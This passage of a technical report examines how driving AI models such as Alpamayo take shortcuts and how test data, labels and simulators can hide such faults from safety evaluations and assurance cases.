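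An inserted vehicle might look unnatural, so the researchers also used cars that were already in the recordings. In one run the car ahead drove on as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a point on its recorded path. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid the stopped car, it slowed by about 2 m/s but hit the car in 13. It hit nothing when the same car drove on.

### Speed history outweighs the cameras

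Cercola and colleagues tested what the plans depended on by removing one input at a time in 120 real clips. Removing the car's motion history changed the planned movement along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In another 120 clips of unusual events, such as road works and dense pedestrian traffic, the ratio was about 12. The cameras had a much larger relative influence on steering.

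This ratio, like the result of giving VAD false speeds, does not prove a fault on its own, because a good planner also relies on its speed. Across 273 recorded scenes with objects near the car's path, planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object. These correlations do not prove a fault either, because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, which a good driver would simply pass. The matched scenes are stronger evidence because the obstacle in them did require braking.

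The researchers also tested the written reasoning by putting a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead and rotating it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the car planned to travel barely changed, increasing by 0.41 metres when it should have decreased.

The rotation changes the image as well as the explanation, so Cercola and colleagues treat this result as supporting evidence only. A stopped vehicle also blocks the lane whichever way it faces, so even a good planner's plan would hardly change. The test is still informative about the explanations, because anyone who relied on them would conclude that the model's decision about stopping had changed. Swapping explanations between real clips altered the plan less than any other change the researchers tried.

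### Adding the missing brake

One possible explanation is that the model cannot produce a braking path at all. Cercola and colleagues ruled this out by correcting the path during its construction. Alpamayo starts from random numbers and refines them into a path in small steps. They left the trained network alone and added a term to each step:

new path = old path + model's own step − η × gradient of the penalty

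Here η sets the strength of the correction. The penalty grows as the path extends beyond a safe stopping point, which lies at:

distance to the obstacle's centre − half its length − distance from the car's rear axle to its front bumper − safety margin

Suppose a car's front bumper is four metres ahead of its rear axle, and the obstacle is another car, four metres long, whose centre is 20 metres ahead of that axle. With a two-metre margin, the first car may move forward 20 − 2 − 4 − 2 = 12 metres.

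With this guidance, intrusions fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. All the remaining intrusions at the original sites involved obstacles eight metres away. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to zero. The model could therefore produce a safe path, but the obstacle in its camera images influenced the plan too little.

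This is a diagnosis more than a repair, because the simulator supplied the obstacle's exact position and size, and the correction was always switched on in the closed-loop test. The correction was also very cautious, leaving a median gap of 18 metres. The researchers then estimated the obstacle's presence and distance from the model's own representation of the images. At the new sites, the best version reduced intrusions to 11.7%, close to the result with exact geometry. But it failed when moved from CARLA's images to AlpaSim's. After refitting, it could detect vehicles again but could not reliably distinguish a stopped car from one moving with the traffic, so it might brake for both.

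Cercola and colleagues explain why tests on recorded driving miss the failure. Human drivers rarely get close to a stationary obstacle while going fast enough to need braking, and nuScenes contains only a handful of such frames. Drivers usually slow down early when they approach a stopped car, so the recorded speed is already falling. A model that continues this trend will match the driver without taking the obstacle into account, much as the policy in the dashboard example matched the driver by following the brake light.

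### Two studies of language as a shortcut

Researchers have also questioned the explanations of models other than Alpamayo. For *More Than Meets the Eye*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of real driving. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations, with access to the true positions of objects and the driver's later path. The researchers then trained versions of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, with different information missing, and scored their plans three seconds ahead.

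| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Without reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Without motion and route data | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| Full version, its decision swapped for a contradictory one | 92.39 | 92.17 |

A model with neither images nor reasoning planned as well as the full model. Giving the full model an instruction incompatible with the scene also made almost no difference. The fall in the fourth row is less surprising, because that model had no information about where it was supposed to go.

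Song and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test by keeping the route unchanged and mirroring the sideways part of the car's recorded movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected from the version trained with reinforcement learning to reason, the explanation still correctly supported one direction while the path went the other way.

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* examines counterfactual reasoning in models that watch accident videos and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. Some were trained to first state what would have had to be different for the accident not to happen. Across five models, this training generally shifted choices towards stopping. Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop in 45.7% of the cases that required it, up from 21.7%. But it also stopped or slowed down in 69% of videos without an accident,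 up from 25%.

To see whether the extra caution came from what was in the video, the researchers masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a piece of background. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was masked. The version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on counterfactuals changed its decision about as often whichever was masked (52.4% of cases for the cause, 54.6% for an irrelevant object and 51.9% for background), so it was sensitive to changes in the picture but did not single out the cause.

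The two studies changed different things, which may explain why reasoning made almost no difference to the plans in Song's study but a large difference to the decisions in the later one. Song and colleagues replaced the text while a trained model was running, and the model could plan a path from its speed and route. The later study compared models after different training, and their output was a one-word decision that followed directly from the text. In both studies, writing an explanation did not make the model act on the visible cause. The studies differ on whether the explanation is harmless, because in the later one it made the models brake more often in normal traffic.

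A model's caution can be mistaken for better reasoning. The later study trained models to plan paths on nuScenes, an existing driving dataset. The version with counterfactual reasoning moved at least half a metre sideways in only 5.55% of the cases where the human driver did, compared with 18.85% for the version without it. Most nuScenes driving is straight ahead, so a model that seldom turns can have a low average error there.

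Other tests have given mixed results on whether a driving model's reasoning affects its actions. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) removed the reasoning from two driving VLAs while leaving the images and motion history, and their paths hardly changed. But *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 does affect its actions, even though the two often don't match. The explanations of another model, ORION, matched its actions well but had no effect on them. The Alpamayo finding is compatible with Cercola's if the reasoning influences the car's actions, but too weakly to stop it. The finding is still evidence against the claim that such explanations never affect actions, and it shows why checking whether they match the actions is not enough to tell whether they affect them.

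### How far the evidence reaches

Every obstacle in Cercola's tests was synthetic or part of a reconstructed scene. The tests do not estimate how often a real car would crash, and the reconstructed images may differ from real ones in ways that weaken the model's response. Some of the obstacles were cars already present in the recordings, so these differences are less likely to be the whole explanation for the weak response, but only a test with real cameras could settle the question.

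The full diagnosis also covers only one model, Alpamayo 1.5, though Cercola and colleagues ran smaller checks on two others. Senna, which outputs decisions in words, chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases whether or not a vehicle was stopped ahead, although it often mentioned the vehicle. VaVAM plans from video and receives no direct information about the car's speed. It swerved more than Alpamayo did, but it collided at the same rate in the same closed-loop scenes and left the road in most runs.

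An obvious remedy is to withhold the misleading input. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* did this for a robot by hiding the original model's action from the module that corrects it. With two hours of human corrections, success at inserting a plug rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. A car cannot do without its speed so easily, and VaVAM's failures suggest that removing the speed input does not by itself make a model respond safely to obstacles. The comparison with Alpamayo is loose, because VaVAM also differs in its training data and design.

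None of these results comes from a car in service, which may have radar, lidar or a separate emergency-braking system that stops it when the planner does not. NVIDIA presents Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for smaller models that run inside vehicles, so its faults could pass to those students. Cercola and colleagues did not test Alpamayo 2 Super or any of its students.

### Changing only the cause

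To show that a model brakes because of an obstacle, a tester has to change the obstacle, hold everything else fixed and measure how the braking changes. The size of that change matters, as well as whether it occurs. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead of its front bumper, and three hypothetical models each plan the next 6.4 seconds.

| Model | Planned distance, clear road | Planned distance, obstacle ahead | Result |
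|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 m | 16 m | Stops for the obstacle |
| B | 51 m | 44 m | Slows, then hits it |
| C | 16 m | 16 m | Stops whether or not it is there |

A test that used only scenes with obstacles would pass both A and C, and a test that checked only whether the obstacle had some effect would pass both A and B. Only a test that compares both distances with the room available would pass A alone. VaVAM became a real example of C when the researchers repeatedly fed it one frozen frame. Its intrusions fell to zero because its planned paths were too short to reach anything.

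The same method can test an explanation if the tester changes the words of the explanation and leaves the scene unchanged. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) does this and measures the resulting path. It also removes from the image the object that the explanation gave as the reason, and records the new explanation and path. If the explanation gives a parked van as the reason for braking, but the model brakes in the same way after the van is removed, the van was not the reason for braking.

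Cercola and colleagues call for matched tests in the real world. On a closed track, engineers could drive towards a soft dummy car, remove it and repeat the approach at the same speed and in the same light. They would have to choose in advance which cause to change, so the test could only check for shortcuts they already suspected.

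## Why test data can hide the same faults

A matched test can check only for shortcuts that engineers already suspect. To find other faults, developers rely mainly on the model's score on a test set, which can share the faults of the training set. The argument against relying on this score has three steps:

1. Developers usually take the test set from the same recordings as the training set and use the same labelling process for both.
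2. The score therefore measures how well the model agrees with more data of the same kind.
3. A fault that both sets share need not lower the score, so a high score is little evidence that the fault is absent.

### What a random split can measure

A test score measures performance on new data only if the test examples are independent of the training examples. A test set of 10,000 unrelated photographs, chosen at random from a larger collection, would meet this condition. If a detector made 200 errors, its error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 2.3%. This would show that the detector had not merely memorised its training images. But if all the photographs came from summer days in Boston, the 2% would apply only to those conditions.

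Some shared faults have no effect on the score. If neither the training set nor the test set contains a wheelchair user at night, a detector that would miss all of them gets the same score as one that would find them all. When a condition is rare but present in the test set, errors on it lower the score slightly, and developers can find them by scoring that condition separately. Misleading correlations can also be found this way if the test set contains exceptions to them. If 5% of the pedestrians in the test set are away from crossings, engineers can score the detector on those people alone and discover that it relies on the crossing stripes. They cannot discover this from the scores if every pedestrian is on a crossing.

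### Frames, streets and repeated scoring

Leakage occurs when information about the test examples gets into training or development. This can easily happen with video. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second and a developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training. The chance that a test frame has at least one immediate neighbour in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. At 10 m/s the car moves only a metre between frames, so the model has usually trained on nearly the same picture.

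Keeping each recording whole prevents this, but cars also return to the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examines the effect on online mapping, in which a model draws the lanes, road edges and crossings around the car from its current sensor data. Lilja, Fu and colleagues measured how many test samples in two public datasets were within five metres of a training sample. They then redivided the data so that the training and test sets came from separate places, and retrained the models. The table gives the mean average precision of one model, MapTRv2.

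| Dataset | Test samples within 5 m of training data | Score with original split | Score with separate places |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 85.5% | 72.7 | 26.2 |
| Argoverse 2 | 41.9% | 65.3 | 55.2 |

With the original nuScenes split, a related model correctly drew road edges completely hidden from its cameras, which suggests that it had memorised the streets. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised its validation score by up to 24.9 points with the original split, but by at most 0.7 points when the training and validation places were separate.

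Memorised places are only part of the explanation, because new streets also have less familiar shapes. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) compared test scenes near the training data with distant ones whose roads had similar shapes. MapTRv2's typical error in drawing the roads was 25% larger in the distant scenes on nuScenes and 7% larger on Argoverse 2. These figures use a different measure from Lilja's, so they do not show what share of the 46.5-point fall came from memorised places.

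Hubbertz and colleagues also made a split in which the training and test roads had different shapes. On Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scored 64.0 with the original split, 49.5 and 57.6 with two splits by place, and 34.1 with the split by shape. Separating training and test roads by place can therefore still leave a test too easy, and the score depends on where the developer draws the boundaries.

The original split is useful for a robotaxi that always drives the same streets, because a test on those streets measures how much the robotaxi benefits from having trained on them. But the test is weak evidence of how well the robotaxi will drive in a new city, or on the same street after roadworks have moved the lanes.

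Repeated scoring on a public test set leaks information even if nobody sees the images. Suppose a team submits 100 versions of a detector, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to a test with 1,000 images. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 scores will be about 92.4% on average, although no version is better than the others. Similar versions tend to make the same errors, so the real effect is usually smaller. Abrecht and colleagues cite evidence that repeated scoring does not necessarily lead developers to choose the wrong model, but can still make its score unreliable. Lilja and colleagues found that separating the training and test locations left the ranking of models largely unchanged. A ranking is enough to choose a model, but an assurance case also requires an estimate of how often that model fails.

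### Objects nobody labelled

If annotators overlook a pedestrian in a training image, training treats that part of the image as background and penalises the model for detecting the person. If they also overlook pedestrians in the test images, the test counts correct detections of those people as false alarms and does not count failures to detect them as errors.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, and the annotators labelled 900 of them. A detector finds 855 of those 900, but only 20 of the other 100, who are mostly small or partly hidden. Its measured recall is 855/900, or 95%, but its true recall is 875/1,000, or 87.5%. The test also counts its 20 correct detections of unlabelled pedestrians as errors.

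Such omissions are common even in professionally labelled data. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, found errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes in a public dataset from Lyft. In a carefully checked 15-second scene from their own organisation's data, the labels had missed 24 objects. In another scene, both the labelling company and the organisation's first audit had missed a motorcycle that was close to the car and visible for less than a second.

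Newer audits have counted errors on a larger scale. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels in KITTI, the dataset from Karlsruhe, were missing or inaccurate. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) covers other classes as well as pedestrians, and also Cityscapes, another set of street images. Several annotators relabeled the images, and experts estimated that the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes.

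The KITTI figure overstates the number of mistakes, because the dataset's designers deliberately left objects unlabelled in areas marked "don't care". Many of the other missing objects were small or ambiguous. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators could identify confidently, the totals were much lower, but 961 objects were still missing from KITTI (equal to 2.4% of the original labels) and 2,229 from Cityscapes (3.6%).

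The detector RT-DETR, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Some of this drop reflects the change in labelling conventions. But the new labels were not simply harder to match, because Grounding DINO, which had not been specially trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. RT-DETR had apparently learned which objects KITTI's annotators tended to ignore, and ignoring them too raised its score against the original labels. On Cityscapes, where the labels had changed less, all the detectors scored somewhat higher with the new labels.

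Labels can also put an object in the wrong place. A rotating lidar typically takes a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at 30 m/s moves three metres in that time. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found that annotators had fitted boxes to lidar points without correcting for when the sensor recorded them. In Argoverse 2 and two truck datasets, boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, and the errors were largest for fast-moving objects. These errors changed benchmark scores by more than a new method typically improves on the previous best. If the training and test labels contain the same displacement, a detector can score well by reproducing it.

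Random labelling errors are less of a problem than consistent ones, because in a test set they usually make a good model look worse, while consistent errors can make a bad model look better. Abrecht and colleagues note that small amounts of label noise may even help a network generalise. Unclear instructions are a likely source of consistent errors, since everyone who follows the instructions may make the same mistake. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, a 2025 taxonomy of 18 kinds of error, lists insufficient guidance as more commonly reported than inaccurate boxes or wrong classes.

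Software can help find bad labels by comparing them with a detector's output, but even the best tools in Penquitt and colleagues' 2025 study missed up to 66% of the errors. The software can miss an unlabeled object if the detector has learned from the same labels to ignore it, because the object is then missing from both the labels and the detector's output.

### When one model labels data for another

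Developers increasingly use models to produce labels. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), an "offboard" perception system labelled the movements of road users. This software runs after the drive, so it does not have to work in real time and can use later frames to identify what was in earlier ones. It is more accurate than the detectors in the car.

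A new model may copy the labelling model's mistakes and then pass a test whose labels contain the same mistakes. Suppose a labelling model finds only 120 of the 200 wheelchair users in some night recordings. A new detector that learns to find only those 120 people has a recall of 100% against these labels, but its true recall is 60%.

*Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) presents a method meant to limit such copying. A large vision-language model labels driving images, and two smaller detectors learn from those labels together. As training proceeds, the method discards more of the labels that seem wrong. Discarding can remove false labels, but it can't add labels for objects the large model missed.

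Errors can also grow when a model learns from its own labels. In *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025), a model trained this way on BDD100K driving images began with poor labels for trucks, buses and motorcycles, and those labels got worse as training continued.

Automatic labels for the road can depend on how people drove. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that software labels the traffic lights in nuPlan, a planning dataset, by inferring their state from how the recorded traffic moves. This supplies labels for lights that the cameras may not show clearly. But if the only car at a junction drove through a red light, the software might label the light green, and the data would not show the violation.

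### How 99% can hide 60%

Even with perfect labels, an average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a detector finds 99% of all pedestrians but only 60% of a group that makes up 1% of them. Its recall r for everyone else follows from:

0.99 × r + 0.01 × 60% = 99%

r ≈ 99.4%

| Group | Pedestrians | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 98,400 | 600 |
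| Total | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |

The small group accounts for 40% of the misses, and the detector is about 66 times as likely to miss someone in that group as someone outside it. Yet if the detector found every member of the group, overall recall would rise only from 99% to 99.4%.

The obvious remedy is to report recall for each group, but a random test set contains few members of a small one. With 1,000 pedestrians, it would contain about ten. If the detector found six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 31% to 83%. For larger samples, the number needed for an interval of plus or minus d is approximately:

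n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.6, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Width of the 95% interval | Members of the group needed | Random pedestrians needed to include that many |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 93 | 9,300 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 36,900 |
| ±2 points | 2,305 | 230,500 |
| ±1 point | 9,220 | 922,000 |

An interval of ±10 points is enough to tell a recall of 60% from one of 99%, but showing with 95% confidence that the group's recall has reached 99% requires testing at least 299 members without a miss. A detector with a true recall of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of detecting all 299, so a practical test would allow a few misses and use a larger sample.

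These numbers assume independent encounters. If a test has m frames of each person and the outcomes in those frames have a correlation of ρ, the required number of frames grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 frames of each person and a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same person, the number of frames needed rises by a factor of 10.5. An interval of ±5 points then takes about 3,875 frames of 194 people instead of 369 independent frames.

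Developers can save effort by looking for members of a rare group instead of waiting for them to appear in random recordings. They still need labels that identify the group, such as a separate class for wheelchair users. They also have to choose the groups before looking at the results. If they test 100 groups with no real difference from the average, about five will appear significantly different by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

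### Better tests and their limits

Splitting by city is stricter than splitting by street, but the result depends on which cities the developer holds back. In Lilja and colleagues' tests on Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scored between 40.5 and 48.8 depending on the choice. A split by city also leaves other shared faults in place if the training and test data were recorded with the same cameras, in the same weather, and labelled under the same instructions.

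Developers can also give grave errors a larger weight in the test score, as they can in the training loss. A weighted score gives each example i a severity sᵢ:

weighted miss rate = Σ sᵢmᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 if the detector missed the object and 0 if it did not. The weights are a judgement, and large ones make the score depend on very few examples. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pedestrians are directly in the car's path and each has a weight of 100, while the others have a weight of 1. The score is then about as precise as an unweighted score based on:

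(Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ² = 1,990² / 100,990 ≈ 39 examples

The National Academies recommend benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios, state how severe the harm in each could be, and require low risk across a range of scenario frequencies. Take the earlier detector that misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and suppose that a miss at night is twice as harmful. If 10% of driving is at night, its risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 2 × 10%, or 2.9%, measured in daytime misses. If 60% is at night, the risk is 12.4%. The detector would meet a limit of 5% in the first case but far exceed it in the second. Developers do not need to know the exact proportions in advance to use these benchmarks, but they still need a complete enough list of scenarios.

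Deliberately shifted test sets contain more difficult conditions than ordinary driving. Sahu and Carlan propose looking for conditions that the test set lacks, adding images of them and checking whether the score falls, as it did in their tests on stop signs and railway tracks. A fall shows a weakness, but it doesn't measure how often the model will fail on the road, because the developer chose the images for their difficulty. Automatic suggestions based on a coverage measure also need a check for realism, since they might combine sunshine, snow and a rainbow. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that many possible inputs will remain untested however many images the developer adds.

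### Simulators built from recordings

Closed-loop simulation can expose errors that build up as a model drives. Comparing a planned path with a recording ignores how road users react to one another, so *NuPlan* (2021) introduced a public closed-loop benchmark based on 1,500 hours of real driving in four cities. But a simulator built from recordings can inherit the gaps and errors in those recordings.

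The simplest simulators replay other road users' recorded movements exactly. If the car under test brakes earlier than the original driver did, the replayed car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Developers can avoid this by using models of other drivers that react to the car under test. But if those models learned from recordings of mostly considerate drivers, they may give way too readily and make a dangerous manoeuvre look safe.

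If a simulator builds its scenes from automatic labels, it leaves out any pedestrian the labelling model missed. A planner can then drive straight through the spot where that pedestrian stood, and the simulator will not record a collision.

Some developers now use generative world models, which learn to produce realistic video of how a scene might continue. Abbaspour and colleagues describe NVIDIA's Cosmos and OpenAI's Sora 2 as world models that can serve as learned simulators. A world model can produce scenes that nobody recorded, but if it was trained on the same journeys as the driving model, it may also place nearly all its pedestrians on crossings. The test would then miss the driving model's reliance on the stripes.

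More simulated driving does not show how often events missing from the recorded data happen on real roads. Suppose a type of event is absent from 1,000 independent recorded journeys. By the rule of three, it could still occur in up to 0.3% of journeys. Simulating a million variations of the same 1,000 journeys would not lower that limit. Developers can add the event themselves and test how the car responds, but they then have to assume how often it occurs.

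Developers can check a simulator by recreating real drives that they did not use to build it and comparing the results. If the simulated car brakes at the same points and leaves the same gaps as the real one, the simulator is probably accurate for that kind of driving. A close match on 1,000 ordinary journeys is much weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate when a person steps out from behind a van, unless the comparison includes real tests of that situation, for example with a dummy on a closed track.

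## Data requirements in the assurance case

Test data can have the same faults as the training data, so an assurance case needs separate claims about the data, for example that they include enough images of stop signs in heavy rain.

As Hawkins summarises it, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to look for insufficiencies in a dataset, find their causes and work out whether each could lead the AI system to violate a safety requirement. They then write a dataset requirement that prevents the insufficiency or limits its effect, and record which safety requirement it supports. For instance, if too few images show heavy rain, the detector may miss stop signs in the rain, so the developers require more of these images. The assurance case must then establish that the dataset meets this requirement and that meeting it is enough.

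### Four criteria and nine properties

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building such arguments. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide it into six stages, which cover the scope of the argument and the model's requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the data stage, developers write requirements under four criteria:

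- **Relevance:** the data resemble what the system will meet in use, including the images from its own sensors.
- **Accuracy:** errors in collecting, processing and labelling the data stay within acceptable limits.
- **Balance:** each class has enough examples.
- **Completeness:** the data for every class include all the conditions that the developers have listed as important.

ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine dataset properties. For each one, the table gives the kind of evidence that Abbaspour and colleagues look for and the nearest part of AMLAS.

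| ISO/PAS 8800 property | Evidence | Nearest part of AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labelling rules, quality checks or measured label errors | Accuracy |
| Correctness | Signs that the data match the real things they are meant to record | Accuracy and relevance |
| Completeness | Coverage targets and checks | Completeness |
| Representativeness | Comparison with the proportions in the ODD | Relevance |
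| Independence | Checks for leakage between datasets | Independent collection of verification data |
| Integrity | Protection against corruption and processing errors | No close match |
| Temporality | Plans for ageing data | Monitoring after deployment |
| Traceability | Records of how developers used the data | Data generation log |
| Verifiability | Objective, repeatable checks | Data validation results |

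Balance is not among the nine properties and can conflict with representativeness, because cars pass some signs far more often than others. AMLAS partly avoids this by using different datasets for different purposes. The development data should be balanced. The verification data need not be, but should contain a larger share of difficult, realistic cases than usual. Developers cannot directly estimate from either dataset how often the car will miss a sign on ordinary journeys, so they still need reweighting or a separate test set with realistic proportions.

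The ISO/PAS 8800 dataset lifecycle runs from requirements through design and implementation to verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks whether the data meet their written requirements, and validation checks whether they suit their intended use. A dataset with 5% night images could pass verification because the requirement was 5%, then fail validation because the car will do half its driving at night.

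Abbaspour and colleagues also examined how well the publications behind popular datasets document these properties. The publications for KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset all provide explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability. They provide only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness, and those for nuScenes and Waymo provide no evidence of independence. The documentation is therefore more useful for repeating an experiment than for ruling out the data faults most relevant to this report.

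### From missed stop signs to five data requirements

Hawkins's road-sign example for BSI begins with a requirement on the whole car and works down to the data.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Detector, in safety terms | Detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres; report a sign that is not there in less than 1% of frames; place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
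| Detector, in machine-learning terms | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs, across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage |
| Data | Five requirements under the four AMLAS criteria |

The example does not give the permitted number of misses. To turn that number into a requirement on the detector, engineers must estimate how many stop signs the car will pass and how many detections its decision software needs before acting. The 80-metre distance depends on the car's top speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road. Hawkins's wording of the limit on false detections is unclear, so the 1% in the table comes from Paterson and colleagues, who use the same example.

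The data requirements and checks are as follows.

| Criterion | Requirement | Check and result |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images sufficiently represent those from the car's own camera | The recording camera is different, but has comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | All signs in the images exist on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so engineers remove signs that do not apply in the UK |
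| Accuracy | Every box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Annotators receive training, and reviewers check a random sample of boxes |
| Balance | Every sign in the British regulations has the same number of images | Engineers merge rare wildlife signs into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | The images include every viable combination of the six listed features | Too few images show heavy rain, so engineers add synthetic ones |

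Hawkins builds the assurance argument in five fragments, which cover the safety requirements, the machine-learning requirements, the data, the training and the verification. They use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each claim to the smaller claims and evidence supporting it. In the AMLAS pattern for the data fragment, the top claim is that the data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model. Two smaller claims support it:

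1. The data requirements are sufficient to make a safe model possible. The evidence is a report that justifies them.
2. The data meet those requirements. The evidence is a set of results for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

The checks in the table support only the claim that the data meet their requirements. Showing that those requirements are sufficient is harder, and Paterson and colleagues list how to justify data criteria from a safety perspective as an open question. A developer can therefore prove that a dataset is balanced without showing that the balance makes the car safe enough.

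### German images and synthetic rain

The example illustrates a method, not a finished product. Hawkins presents it as a single pass through a process that would normally repeat many times. Even so, several of the example's checks are too weak for the claims they are meant to support.

Stop signs are red octagons in both Germany and Britain, so German images can teach a detector what a British stop sign looks like. The check is weaker for other signs, because removing German signs does not add missing British ones. For example, if the German images contained no 40 speed limit sign, the detector would never have trained on a common British sign. Most signs also stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain. A detector that had learned to rely on this position might do worse in Britain, and none of the reported checks would reveal it.

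Hawkins notes that the images should reflect where the camera sits on the car, but the reported check covers only the camera's performance and resolution. In the simulator tests by Embacher and colleagues, moving the cameras from an SUV to a subcompact lowered detection scores considerably. The BSI example also starts training from a network developed for an autonomous truck, and none of the five requirements covers that network's training data.

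Merging the rare wildlife signs makes the class sizes equal without adding any images. Suppose the merged class has 1,200 images, of which 1,100 show deer signs, 80 show horse signs and 20 show toad signs. A detector that missed every toad sign would still find 98% of the class. Merging is reasonable if the car should respond to all wildlife signs the same way, for instance by slowing down. But it changes the requirement for equal numbers of each sign, and the assurance case should state and justify that change.

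The completeness requirement covers combinations of features, but the reported check found a shortage in one level of one feature, heavy rain. A developer would also have to count how often heavy rain occurs together with darkness, damage and the other features, and there are 1,728 combinations in all. Engineers fill the gap with artificial images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. Reviewers then check a random sample of these images.

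Synthetic rain may omit effects that matter to a detector. For example, a generator might add streaks to the air but no drops to the lens. If both the training and verification data contain its images, a detector could score well without being tested with drops on the lens. Having a separate team create the verification data, as Hawkins recommends, would not prevent this if that team used the same generator. A few hundred images of real rain, kept for verification alone, would be a better test.

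Hawkins reports that the chosen model keeps the required score of 0.90 in fog up to an artificial haze level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues call a plot with the same limit illustrative, so the 0.5 limit should not count as measured evidence. Even a measured limit would need to be related to visibility in metres. Hawkins also wants to show that the detector is at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, which would require testing people on the same scenes.

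### Missing the same sign in every frame

The requirement to detect a sign in 95% of frames allows the detector to miss it in the other 5%. As a car approaches a sign, its camera records many frames, so the detector may seem very unlikely to miss the sign in all of them.

Suppose the car may miss one stop sign per million miles and passes 50 stop signs every 1,000 miles. It would pass 50,000 signs in a million miles, so the permitted chance of missing each one is 0.002%. If misses in successive frames were independent, the chance of missing a sign in four frames in a row would be:

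0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000625%

This is well within the limit, and at ten frames a second the car would collect those four frames in less than half a second. But, as with repeated views of a pedestrian, the misses often share a cause, such as a branch in front of the sign. Suppose the detector misses 4% of signs in every frame for reasons like this, and misses the remaining signs in about 1.04% of frames. With the same number of frames per sign, its overall miss rate is:

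0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 1.04% ≈ 5%

The detector meets the 95% requirement but misses one sign in 25 entirely. Over a million miles, the car would miss 2,000 signs instead of one. Hawkins does not multiply the frame errors in this way, but the example's detector requirements set no limit on consecutive misses. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes such a limit as one possible safety requirement.

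False detections are also more dangerous when they share a cause. At ten frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames averages one every ten seconds. Requiring several detections in a row would filter out isolated errors, but not the repeated errors caused by an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) explains why the calculation has to depend on conditions. In its example, a car waits to turn left while another approaches, and errors in the estimated position of the other car lead to a wrong estimate of its speed. According to the paper, it is reasonable to treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but not errors caused by the approaching car's reflective surface, because the surface stays the same.

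They break the chance of a crash caused by a perception error into three parts:

chance of crash = chance of the scenario × chance of a dangerous series of errors in it × chance that those errors lead to a crash

They then calculate the middle term separately for each condition that affects perception:

chance of errors in the scenario = Σ (chance of errors in condition j × share of the scenario in condition j)

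The following invented figures apply the second formula to a stop sign.

| Condition | Share of approaches | Chance of missing the sign altogether | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
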